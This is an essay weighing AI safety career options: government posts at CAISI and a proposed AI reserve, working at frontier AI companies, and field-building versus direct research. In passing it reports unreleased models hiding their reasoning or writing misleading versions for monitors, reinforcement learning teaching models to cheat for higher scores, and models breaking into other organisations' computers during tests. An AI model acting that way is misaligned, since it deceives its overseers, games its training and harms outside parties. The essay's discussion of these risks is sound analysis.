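Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company gets an offer to run a team at CAISI. The researcher thinks the good done in two years there would outweigh the lost shares, lost pay and disruption by 25%. If the job ends in the first week, the researcher bears all of those losses and achieves nothing. Accepting makes sense only if the chance of that is below 20%, because at 20% the expected good equals the losses (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Someone who put the risk at 5% before April 2026, and at 25% afterwards, should now turn the offer down.

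The effect will be strongest on people who have recently worked at frontier AI companies, because they have the most to give up and their company ties are the most likely to cause problems. A professor on loan under the IPA, by contrast, can go back to the university. So CAISI may still fill its posts, but with fewer people who have seen from the inside how companies train and test their models.

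Candidates also have to consider whether the officials backing their offer will stay in their jobs. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the AI adviser David Sacks had moved to an advisory council, that his colleague Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month, and that a senior aide to the national cyber director was also leaving. Burns had support in the Commerce Department, but that was not enough once people at the White House objected.

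No one knows how many candidates have turned down a government job because of what happened to Burns. The administration's quarrel was with one company, so a researcher from Google or a university may reasonably see much less risk. The long search for a new director is equally consistent with a shortage of willing candidates and with an administration that had other priorities. Tech Force also filled hundreds of posts after April, but its recruits are mostly at the start of their careers, and few will have had to sell a large shareholding.

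### A reserve of outside experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a national AI reserve corps to avoid many of these obstacles. The government would choose experts and give them security clearances in advance, train them together and call them up in an emergency. They would keep their normal jobs and, when called up, get pay and job protection similar to a military reservist's.

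The main advantage is that slow steps, such as a year-long clearance, take place before anyone needs the expert. The government would also get people who work with the latest models every day, without paying hundreds of specialists full-time.

The idea dates back to at least 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended a part-time civilian reserve of digital experts. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to create one, but it did not become law. A July 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, discusses the latest attempt.

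That attempt began with the White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11. It gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. A few planning meetings would probably be enough to meet that deadline. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the memorandum left open how the reserve would be created, and Small Wars Journal called the concept "novel and untested".

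The first public sign of progress was a draft recruitment page that OPM said its staff had published by mistake. The page was briefly online at scout.gov on 1 December, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which summarises a Washington Sun report. The page described volunteers who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. OPM confirmed that the draft reflected Trump's order.

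The draft differs from the institute's proposal in two potentially important ways. The roles appear to be unpaid, and applicants must be US citizens with security clearances. If applicants need a clearance before they apply, the reserve will draw mostly on people who already do defence or intelligence work and miss many experts at AI companies. The government would then lose the main benefit of clearing people in advance.

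Members would probably become "special government employees", a status for people who work for the government part-time or briefly. They can serve for up to 130 days, which is probably enough for emergencies. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that Sacks's White House role ended in March after he reached this limit, although the days were not consecutive.

Conflicts of interest will be harder to handle. According to Dagens, officials said volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. If a reserve had 20 people from each of five leading companies and one company's model caused an emergency, the rule would exclude the 20 people who know that model best. The other 80 would all work for its competitors. Academics and nonprofit researchers could fill some of the gap, but few know the internal systems of a frontier AI company.

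OPM was still working on these rules with federal ethics officials when the draft appeared. Dan Meyer, a lawyer, told the Washington Sun that unpaid service under such rules "has been tried, and it has been difficult." The Army has had similar trouble with Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that recruits from Cloudflare, Reddit and the investment firm Sutter Hill had followed the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta into the unit, and that ethics watchdogs wanted answers.

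A reserve would also supply much less work than its membership suggests. Two hundred people giving ten days a year each would provide 2,000 days, about as much as nine full-time employees. According to Dagens, Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists warned in the Washington Sun's report that a "band aid" of outside advisers would not be enough. The government's main cybersecurity agency alone has lost more than a thousand people, and outside volunteers can't help with a weakness in a government system until someone on the permanent staff notices it.

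## The case for and against working at a frontier AI company

Many of the people governments most want to hire to test AI models work at frontier AI companies, which pay far better and already have the models. People who want to reduce the risks from AI disagree about whether anyone should work at these companies.

The usual advice is cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives only "it's complicated" as its recommendation. 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at these companies are among the best available for preventing a catastrophe, and that most of the others mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

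In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He still took the job because he thought it might be the best way available to him to help.

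Others think nobody should work at a frontier AI company. In the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly told people who had joined a company to influence it that they were "deluded" and should quit.

### Models that outsiders can't study

One reason to join a frontier AI company is that its safety researchers can study its newest models before release, with more computing power and engineering help than almost anyone outside has. They can also get their work used more easily. An outside researcher needs someone at the company to read a paper, believe it and act on it. Inside the company, persuading the right people is part of a manager's job, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post by a researcher about to join a company's safety team.

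Access matters more now that companies withhold their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources said that the most advanced of these sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A researcher studying why may not be able to reproduce the behaviour in a model that anyone can download.

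Plenty of good safety research needs no such access, though. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped pioneer "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users. Companies later took up the idea, and the same forum post claims that most promising research agendas began outside them. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz suggested to Benjamin Todd that researchers could still learn a lot about the inner workings of models from freely available ones, but that aligning the best open model was probably quite different from aligning Anthropic's newest one. Todd agreed that it depends on the project. Some outsiders, including UK AISI, also get early access.

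Access to the newest models is a strong reason to work at a frontier AI company for researchers studying behaviour that first appears in those models, but a weak one for those working on theory or on much of the research into how models work.

### Research posts and implementation posts

Some safety work can only be done at a frontier AI company. MATS found that these companies have two kinds of technical safety job. Researchers devise and test new methods, and implementation staff build those methods into the models that customers use. Implementation staff have to make one kind of behaviour safer without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

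Suppose a research team finds a training change that cuts the share of tasks on which a model lies about its results from 4% to 1%, but also makes the model refuse more harmless requests and fail more coding tasks. An implementation engineer has to find a version that keeps most of the gain without those losses, probably before a release date that someone else set. If nobody finds one, the company may well ship the model without the change. Todd argued similarly on the podcast that an idea does little good until someone works out the details of putting it into the product.

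This is probably the best argument for being inside a company, but it applies to few of the people who use it. Implementation jobs require senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to acquire, and companies fill most of these jobs with their own engineers. MATS reports that outsiders from fellowships have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they know how to evaluate language models. However, good alternatives to those research jobs exist elsewhere. The argument does apply to engineers who already work on a company's products, since they could do a lot of good by moving to the team that makes those products safer.

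### Safety work that speeds up the product

Customers want models that do what they ask, so alignment research can also help a company sell its models. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's ratings of a model's answers. It made models easier to control and also made chatbots good enough to attract a lot of investment. 80,000 Hours accepts that this technique arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall.

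The net effect of working at a frontier AI company depends heavily on the job, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company with 5,300 staff, about the size of Anthropic in late 2026, brings dangerous AI forward by one year. If 1,100 people work on AI safety, as in McAleese's 2025 count, the field loses 1,100 person-years of work that it could have finished in time. Divided equally among the company's staff, the loss is about 0.2 person-years, or eleven weeks, per employee. A safety researcher who does two years of useful work there more than makes up for their share. Someone who designs bigger training runs might contribute 20 times as much to the speed-up as the average employee, and so be responsible for a loss of about four person-years.

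The one year and the factor of 20 are both invented. The calculation also leaves out rivals, who may speed up in response, and it counts only lost time as a harm, though an employee might also help build the system that causes the disaster. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours notes that if progress slows now while the world's computing power keeps growing, later progress could be faster, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones.

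Todd thinks people disagree about these jobs mostly because they disagree about the odds of disaster. Those who believe alignment research can't succeed in time will see no value in the researcher's two years, so the work can't justify even eleven weeks. On that view, the only useful work is getting development stopped. But people who think AI will be developed regardless, and that humanity will probably survive, will want as many good safety researchers at the companies as possible.

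Carlsmith falls somewhere between the two. He supports a coordinated halt to developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists understand it much better, but doesn't want to rely on one. A temporary halt only provides time, and someone has to use that time to make the systems safe.

### Who would take the post instead

Many applicants reason that someone less careful would otherwise get the job. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which would make things worse if the work is harmful. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of good people.

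The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway has to apply to good work as well as harmful work. An engineer who uses it to excuse speeding up a product can't also take full credit for safety research that someone else would have done. Safety jobs at companies attract far more good applicants than there are openings, so the runner-up is probably nearly as capable.

The remaining difference between a hire and the runner-up is in their values. For a safety research post, that difference is small, because the runner-up most likely worries about AI too. The runner-up for an ordinary engineering post may not worry at all, but the work in those posts does the most to speed up AI development. A careful person in such a post does good only by influencing the company. When a commenter asked what would happen if worried staff resigned en masse, Holly answered that "almost nothing would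 change", because the companies follow their own agenda whoever works for them.

### Whether insiders change what companies do

Employees have power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned within days after staff threatened to leave. But the staff used their power to reverse a decision by the board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission.

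Safety staff at OpenAI did much worse on their own. In spring 2024, several senior members of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. After the resignations, the company dissolved the team. Todd said in May 2026 that "pretty much everyone's quit OpenAI who was especially safety concerned".

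Supporters of inside influence have examples too. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied safety measures to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for people already at these companies, credits OpenAI employees with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments" about the company's political activities. The value of such commitments depends on whether companies keep them when that becomes expensive, and Anthropic has since dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

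Good evidence of inside influence would be a decision that staff had already asked for, that cost the company money or slowed it down, and that bad publicity, customers or regulators would not have forced. Comparing companies would also help. If influence works, a company with many worried employees should make such decisions more often than a rival with few.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether worried staff can influence frontier AI companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Bloomberg had estimated in March that only about 370 people at AI companies focused on safety, so most signatories must do other jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributed the pauses partly to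 such concerns. The pauses delayed the companies' work, and staff had asked for something like them. But both companies' models had just broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and a company with no worried staff would probably have paused after that too. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. By their account, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks are. People who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and two dozen is a tiny share of the staff. Still, the letter suggests the worry is widespread.

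The same report contains the best recent evidence for influence. Both companies have kept powerful models back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the main stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay meets the first condition because the company lost time, but it is not public whether staff had pressed for it. Holding back a model that might attack other companies' computers is also ordinary commercial prudence, so a company would do it even if its staff had no influence.

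On this evidence, employees may well affect when and how a company releases a model, but they seem to have much less effect on whether it trains the next one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that its business plan depends on AI that helps to improve AI. Anthropic is the company with the most worried staff, so this counts against a strong version of the argument that employees can influence what a company does.

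Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, described the same problem. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". If that is right, hiring more people who understand the danger will do little to change a company's direction.

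A more modest argument for joining is that, even at a reckless company, a few worried people could take easy precautions that nobody else had taken, and raise the alarm if something went badly wrong. Todd takes this idea seriously because the first few precautions probably do the most good. But he warned that few people can stand working for a company whose mission they reject, and that those who try tend to leave after a couple of years. Companies may also show their most sensitive work only to senior staff, so a newcomer who joins to raise the alarm could wait years to see anything worth reporting.

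### Shares worth $40 million

Pay at these companies is now very high. Anthropic's employee costs reached $1.7 billion in one quarter, or about $107,000 per worker each month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, more than six times the ordinary federal pay ceiling in Washington, although the costs presumably include shares and benefits as well as salary. A year earlier, a commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

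The shares are worth much more than the salaries. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each. The typical employee probably has a good deal less, because many joined recently and at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*).

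If a decision not to release a model cut the share price by 10%, someone with the average holding would lose more than $4 million. One reader therefore urged Carlsmith, whose work affects how Anthropic judges its own model, to refuse equity. An Anthropic employee replied that they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when they argued for costly safety measures. They thought colleagues, status and the fear of hurting people's feelings distorted their judgement far more. The employee accepted someone else's objection that people can't see all their own biases. Their first reply is not very reassuring either, because it lists several other sources of bias.

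Carlsmith decided to take the shares for now and reconsider later, and was open about wanting the money partly for personal reasons, such as family and financial security. He also raised the option of paying safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value. This looks like a good policy because it would remove the most obvious conflict of interest without making safety jobs worse paid than jobs that make models more capable. Employees without shares would still have a financial stake in keeping their salaries, but a much smaller one.

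The money can do good as well. Another Anthropic employee, who has made a binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, wrote in the same discussion that the company adds $3 for every $1 that early staff donate, on up to half of their equity, and $1 for every $1 that later staff donate, on up to a quarter. A later employee with $40 million in equity could thus direct $20 million to charity by giving $10 million. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. These donations are still a poor reason to choose a particular job, because a salesperson's shares do as much good as a safety researcher's.

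High pay also makes it hard to leave, especially while shares are still vesting (becoming the employee's property in stages). The stock-market listing could make leaving easier, since staff who can sell their shares can afford to take almost any job, including one in government.

Colleagues are a subtler influence, and Todd expects people to become more like those they work with. He also thinks it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that the most useful job is at a famous, well-paid company. He suggests that people write down in advance what would make them leave, and give the list to friends who will hold them to it. A precise condition works better than a general promise to stay alert, because standards can slip gradually. A researcher might, for example, decide to resign if the company internally deploys a model that has failed the company's own safety tests. One of Holly's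 commenters also suggested living well below the salary and keeping most friends outside the company.

### Who can speak freely

Holly thinks the greatest harm is that these jobs keep people from "speaking out about AI danger". Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and people outside stay quiet because they have friends at the companies or hope to work there. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. It dropped the practice after a public outcry.

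Terms vary a lot between companies and teams. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that no longer being able to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

In September 2026 two senior Anthropic employees spoke bluntly, which is evidence against the claim that a company job silences people. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But both men lead teams, and dismissing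 them would hurt the company. A junior researcher might not feel as safe speaking out.

Coxon got more attention by leaving. The posts announcing his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk then surged and the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon had an audience because of his three years inside, which is some reason to think that joining a company and later leaving can be useful. But nobody can plan on getting this much attention. Several researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and drawn far less, and a person can only resign this way once.

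### The people other employers lose

No one seems to have published the share of safety researchers who work for companies. Bloomberg counted 370 at companies, and McAleese counted 600 technical safety staff at all kinds of employers. If all 600 worked elsewhere, companies would employ 370 out of 970, or 38%. Some of the 600 worked at companies, which raises the share, but other employers have grown since McAleese's count, which lowers it. The share is probably between a third and a half, though the two counts define safety work differently.

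Carlsmith took seriously the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. People in one place may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and a mistake by that company would affect a large part of the field at once. He replied that the job suited him better at Anthropic than anywhere else, and that having many colleagues with a similar focus has some benefits, but admitted that he was otherwise mostly "biting the bullet". Not everyone can rely on this reasoning, because few people have an offer for a job that exists at only one company.

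When a good researcher joins a frontier AI company, other employers probably lose more than the company gains. If the researcher turns Anthropic down, it can choose from many other strong applicants and pay whatever the next one wants. A testing group or government office that loses the same person may have to leave the post empty. Independent groups can also say publicly that a company should not have released a model, which the company's own staff will rarely do.

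Some people leave frontier AI companies for government or independent work. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to UK AISI, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the influential forecast *AI 2027*. Their company experience was useful training for independent work, but such experience can also be a handicap, as Collin Burns found at CAISI.

### Different jobs, different answers

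The arguments above apply to some company jobs much more than to others.

| Job | Main benefit | Main harm | Can people do it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Better methods, tested on the newest models | May make products more useful and speed up progress | Often |
| Putting safety methods into products | Customers get safer models | The same, more directly | No |
| Security | Protects models from theft | Protects the company's lead as well | Not for that company's models |
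| Policy | Informs governments about the technology | A company helps to write its own rules | Yes |
| Making models more capable | Skills, contacts and money | Less time to make AI safe | Not at the same scale |

The case for working at a frontier AI company is strongest for security roles. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models is useful regardless of how responsible the company is, because a stolen model could end up with someone worse. Doubts about whether employees can influence a company from the inside also matter less for these roles, because few security staff need to persuade their managers to accept slower progress.

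The decision is closer for safety research. Working at a company makes sense for someone whose project needs unreleased models and whose results the company will publish or use. Someone whose project would work equally well on a public model should probably do it at a nonprofit, a university or a government institute, where it is easier to follow an original idea. A researcher about to join a safety team expected most newcomers at companies to work on someone else's agenda.

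Policy jobs are harder to justify for anyone who wants strict regulation, because they would have to represent the company's position. Carlsmith thought he would probably push for strict regulation harder than Anthropic does. A reader asked why the company's lobbying didn't reflect the fears that so many of its employees share. Employees in other roles can still help, for example by giving governments evidence that a model is dangerous.

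Most people who worry about catastrophe should avoid jobs that make models more capable. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted defended such jobs as training for later safety work. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field. But a researcher who runs large training projects at a frontier AI company has far more effect than the average conference author. They could also learn many of the same skills at a company that only builds applications. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its success, and applies the same test to jobs in sales, marketing and fundraising.

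One part of its advice now looks out of date. In 2024 it said work on finished models, such as fine-tuning, was less likely to speed up progress than building larger ones. Companies do much of their reinforcement learning at that later stage, and Mills names it as one of the techniques behind the rapid improvement in 2026. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. An engineer who took a fine-tuning job in 2024 because it seemed fairly harmless may now be working on one of the main causes of the problem.

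People who apply for safety jobs may also end up doing other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety posts to apply for other roles, and companies may move employees to a different project after they start. Before accepting, an applicant should ask who decides what the team works on and whether the last few people in the post are still doing safety work.

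## Training newcomers or doing the work now

Field-building means bringing people into a field and training, placing or funding them. The usual case for it is the multiplier argument. A researcher who takes a safety job adds at most one person's work to the field, while someone who spends the same time bringing in two good people may add more.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving illustrates the argument with a person who could spend a short time either doing direct work or persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for life. Persuading the friend would nearly double what the person achieves in a career. Bergal notes that this depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

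Bergal thinks many of the people who narrowly get hired at places like METR, UK AISI and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting field-building organisations or joining them early. Bergal has a professional stake in this view, because Bergal's team funds field-building and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. But Bergal chose that team over technical grantmaking, after working half-time on each, because field-building seemed several times more valuable.

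### Growth early, research late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers when to do each kind of work. He argues for waiting on the grounds that people see distant problems poorly. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safe, then learn that another risk was larger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Those ten years of work would probably achieve more when the danger is nearer.

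Other kinds of work lose value if people put them off. Correcting a field's direction helps more when the field still has a long way to go, and a degree is worth more to someone with decades left to use it. Movement building gains the most from an early start, because recruits can bring in further recruits. Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

Ord also considered research that has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. This is a reason to begin some research early, but he was less sure of this point than of his others and couldn't say how many years ahead to start.

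Ord concluded that people should concentrate on growth, training and choosing a direction for about a decade, then do more direct research. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth might be worth ten times as much as it would be later. He also allowed for some early research, partly because a movement that stays too abstract struggles to attract anyone.

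This advice assumed there was plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His decade of growth ended in 2024. Ord's reasoning favours direct work as the danger gets closer, so anyone who uses the essay to defend field-building now has to show that enough time is left.

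### When two recruits overtake one researcher

Suppose a researcher spends a year on field-building and then goes back to research. That year brings in two recruits, who start useful work 1.5 years after the field-building began. Each is 60% as productive as the researcher, 80% of such recruits stay in the field, and half would not have joined otherwise. The gain is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 person-years of work each year after that.

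The researcher gave up one person-year. The recruits start after 1.5 years and then need 1/0.48, or about 2.1, years to make up for it. So field-building overtakes direct work only if more than about 3.6 years remain. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Person-years gained per later year | Years needed to overtake direct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| One recruit | 0.24 | 5.7 |
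| Four recruits | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| Recruits are as productive as the researcher | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| Only half stay | 0.30 | 4.8 |
| Only a tenth would not have come otherwise | 0.10 | 11.9 |
| Recruits start useful work after one year | 0.48 | 3.1 |
| Recruits start useful work after three years | 0.48 | 5.1 |
| Those who would have come anyway arrive a year sooner | 0.48, plus 0.48 once | 2.6 |

The share of recruits who would not have entered the field otherwise matters most and is the least well known. Half is probably too high for junior researchers, because a recruit who takes one of the few supervised places mostly displaces another good applicant. Half is more plausible for experienced managers or people who know how governments work.

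The researcher's own replaceability, however, favors field-building. If a research employer can hire someone nearly as good, the field might lose only 0.3 person-years from the researcher's absence instead of a full one, and field-building then overtakes direct work after 2.1 years. This is probably the best argument for Bergal's claim about people who barely get hired, since they are the easiest to replace.

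The argument for training newcomers instead of doing research works only if the field-building job is harder to fill than the research job. In one example from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

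Not every researcher could do such a job well. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal he didn't know how many of these hires could start or shape a field-building organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt would rather see working researchers spend more of their time on field-building. MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students.

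### How much time is left

The table counts the years until more human research would no longer help. Nobody knows when that will be, and forecasts of very capable AI are only a rough substitute. Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed several such forecasts in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd's central estimate was about 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028, based on a forecast for AI that can pass a demanding two-hour Turing test. An average of several other forecasts was 2030.

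On the example's first set of numbers, someone who starts a year of field-building in December 2026 would not overtake someone doing direct work until about July 2030. That leaves three years before Kidd's central estimate and little or no time before the 2030 average. These forecasts are nearly a year old, and AI improved quickly in 2026, so the forecasters may now expect less time.

A single estimate of how much time remains is a poor guide to the decision, because field-building can yield much more than direct work if there is plenty of time and at most one person-year less if there isn't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that two years remain and an 80% chance that eight do. Field-building yields 0.24 person-years in the short case and 3.12 in the long one, an average of about 2.5, while direct work yields one person-year in either case.

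Kidd argues for giving the early scenarios extra weight, because the world would be less prepared and the danger greater. That is sensible, but for direct work to be the better choice, a year of work would have to be worth about 11 times as much in the two-year case as in the eight-year case.

One commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, would already cut back on the earliest stages of recruitment, partly because many newcomers may never catch up with AI at research. Bergal replied that short timelines are mainly a reason not to work with school pupils. In Bergal's experience, newcomers often do useful work within a year, some while still at university. If so, recruitment remains worthwhile on all but the shortest forecasts, though the average newcomer may take longer than a year.

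### What programmes know about their results

Coefficient Giving ran the largest survey of how people came to the field. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only 2% named MATS, which was still new.

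This is decent evidence that such programmes influence people who end up in the field, but much weaker evidence about how many people they add. Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through the programmes it was assessing, and respondents may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. Most of the influences also date from 2020 to 2022. A survey of people who joined can't show how many others attended the same groups and lost interest, or how many respondents would have joined without them.

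Several programmes can also each count the same person. Neel Nanda, who nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and is now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about a rationality-themed Harry Potter story, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. If each programme on that list claimed his career, their combined total would overstate how many people the field had gained.

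80,000 Hours makes a rough attempt to allow for this. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with a tenth of those careers, or about 100. Even if BlueDot had employed its current team of seven for five years, that would be about three careers per staff-year, compared with 0.8 in the worked example.

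The tenth is an assumption, and 1,000 also seems high. McAleese counted 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025, so BlueDot's former students would make up nearly all of it. Even if his count missed half the field, they would be close to half of it. Either BlueDot counts many jobs that McAleese left out, or many of its students were already in the field or on their way there. The two endorsements of field-building are also not independent, because 80,000 Hours is a field-builder funded partly by Coefficient Giving, and Bergal commented on drafts of its article.

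In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between late 2021 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni. The share still in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, but people with good news are more likely to answer. Independent research also covers very different situations, from a funded project to the time between unsuccessful job applications. One respondent had applied for safety jobs "for years now" and had begun to doubt that getting one would make much difference.

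The survey also asked what would have happened without MATS, and 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed. Only 68% had published any alignment research, so the 78% must be a share of those who answered the question. The answers are weak evidence of MATS's effect on careers, because "possibly" covers almost any likelihood and someone could have had a career in the field without that paper. MATS also brought a publication forward by more than six months for 10% of alumni and by one to six months for another 14%.

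Founders gave more striking answers. Marius Hobbhahn, who started the model-testing nonprofit Apollo Research, said it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Someone at the research group Timaeus found the question very hard, but guessed that the group's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, more than a year later. One organisation like Apollo could easily be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, but the percentage of alumni still in the field would hardly reflect that.

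The newer figure, for those who finished before 2025, is similar at about 80%, and MATS adds that 10% of them have co-founded a startup in the field. In an earlier follow-up of 36 people who had stayed on for an extension of the programme, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety about five months later.

A further survey in late 2025 drew 123 replies, and MATS treats the results as an upper limit because successful alumni were more likely to take part. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV saves the employer some work but may otherwise only decide which of two good applicants gets a job.

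Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, including MATS, and also estimates that about 80% of alumni are still in AI safety. Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles, which he thought were a third to a half of all alumni, and used AI tools and his own quick judgement to decide who worked in the field. He warned readers not to treat the result as firm.

The method probably overstates the share. Someone who has moved to a bank has less reason to list an AI safety fellowship, and some of the profiles belonged to people who were still fellows. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, so several programmes could count the same person as a success. The agreement with MATS's figure is less reassuring than it looks, because MATS supplied a third of the profiles and both methods favour people who stayed in the field.

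Even a perfect retention figure would leave out a lot. The forum post *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that someone can count as a successful placement and still be in a job that fits them badly, or burn out quickly.

### A comparison with rejected applicants

None of these surveys has a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that nobody seemed to have worked out how many people would have entered AI safety without a given fellowship. It also found that some programmes' placement figures differed between their own pages.

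A fellowship could roughly estimate its effect on careers without turning anyone away for the sake of research. It already ranks applicants, and earlier evidence suggests that the last people admitted barely differ from the best of those rejected. It could check what both groups are doing two years later. If 80% of the admitted group and 60% of the rejected group were working in AI safety, the fellowship's effect would be about 20 percentage points, a quarter of the 80% it would otherwise advertise.

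A study would need about 80 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a gap that size, and about 290 in each for a gap between 80% and 70%. MATS admits about 120 people at a time, so it could probably fill the groups of 80 from a few cohorts.

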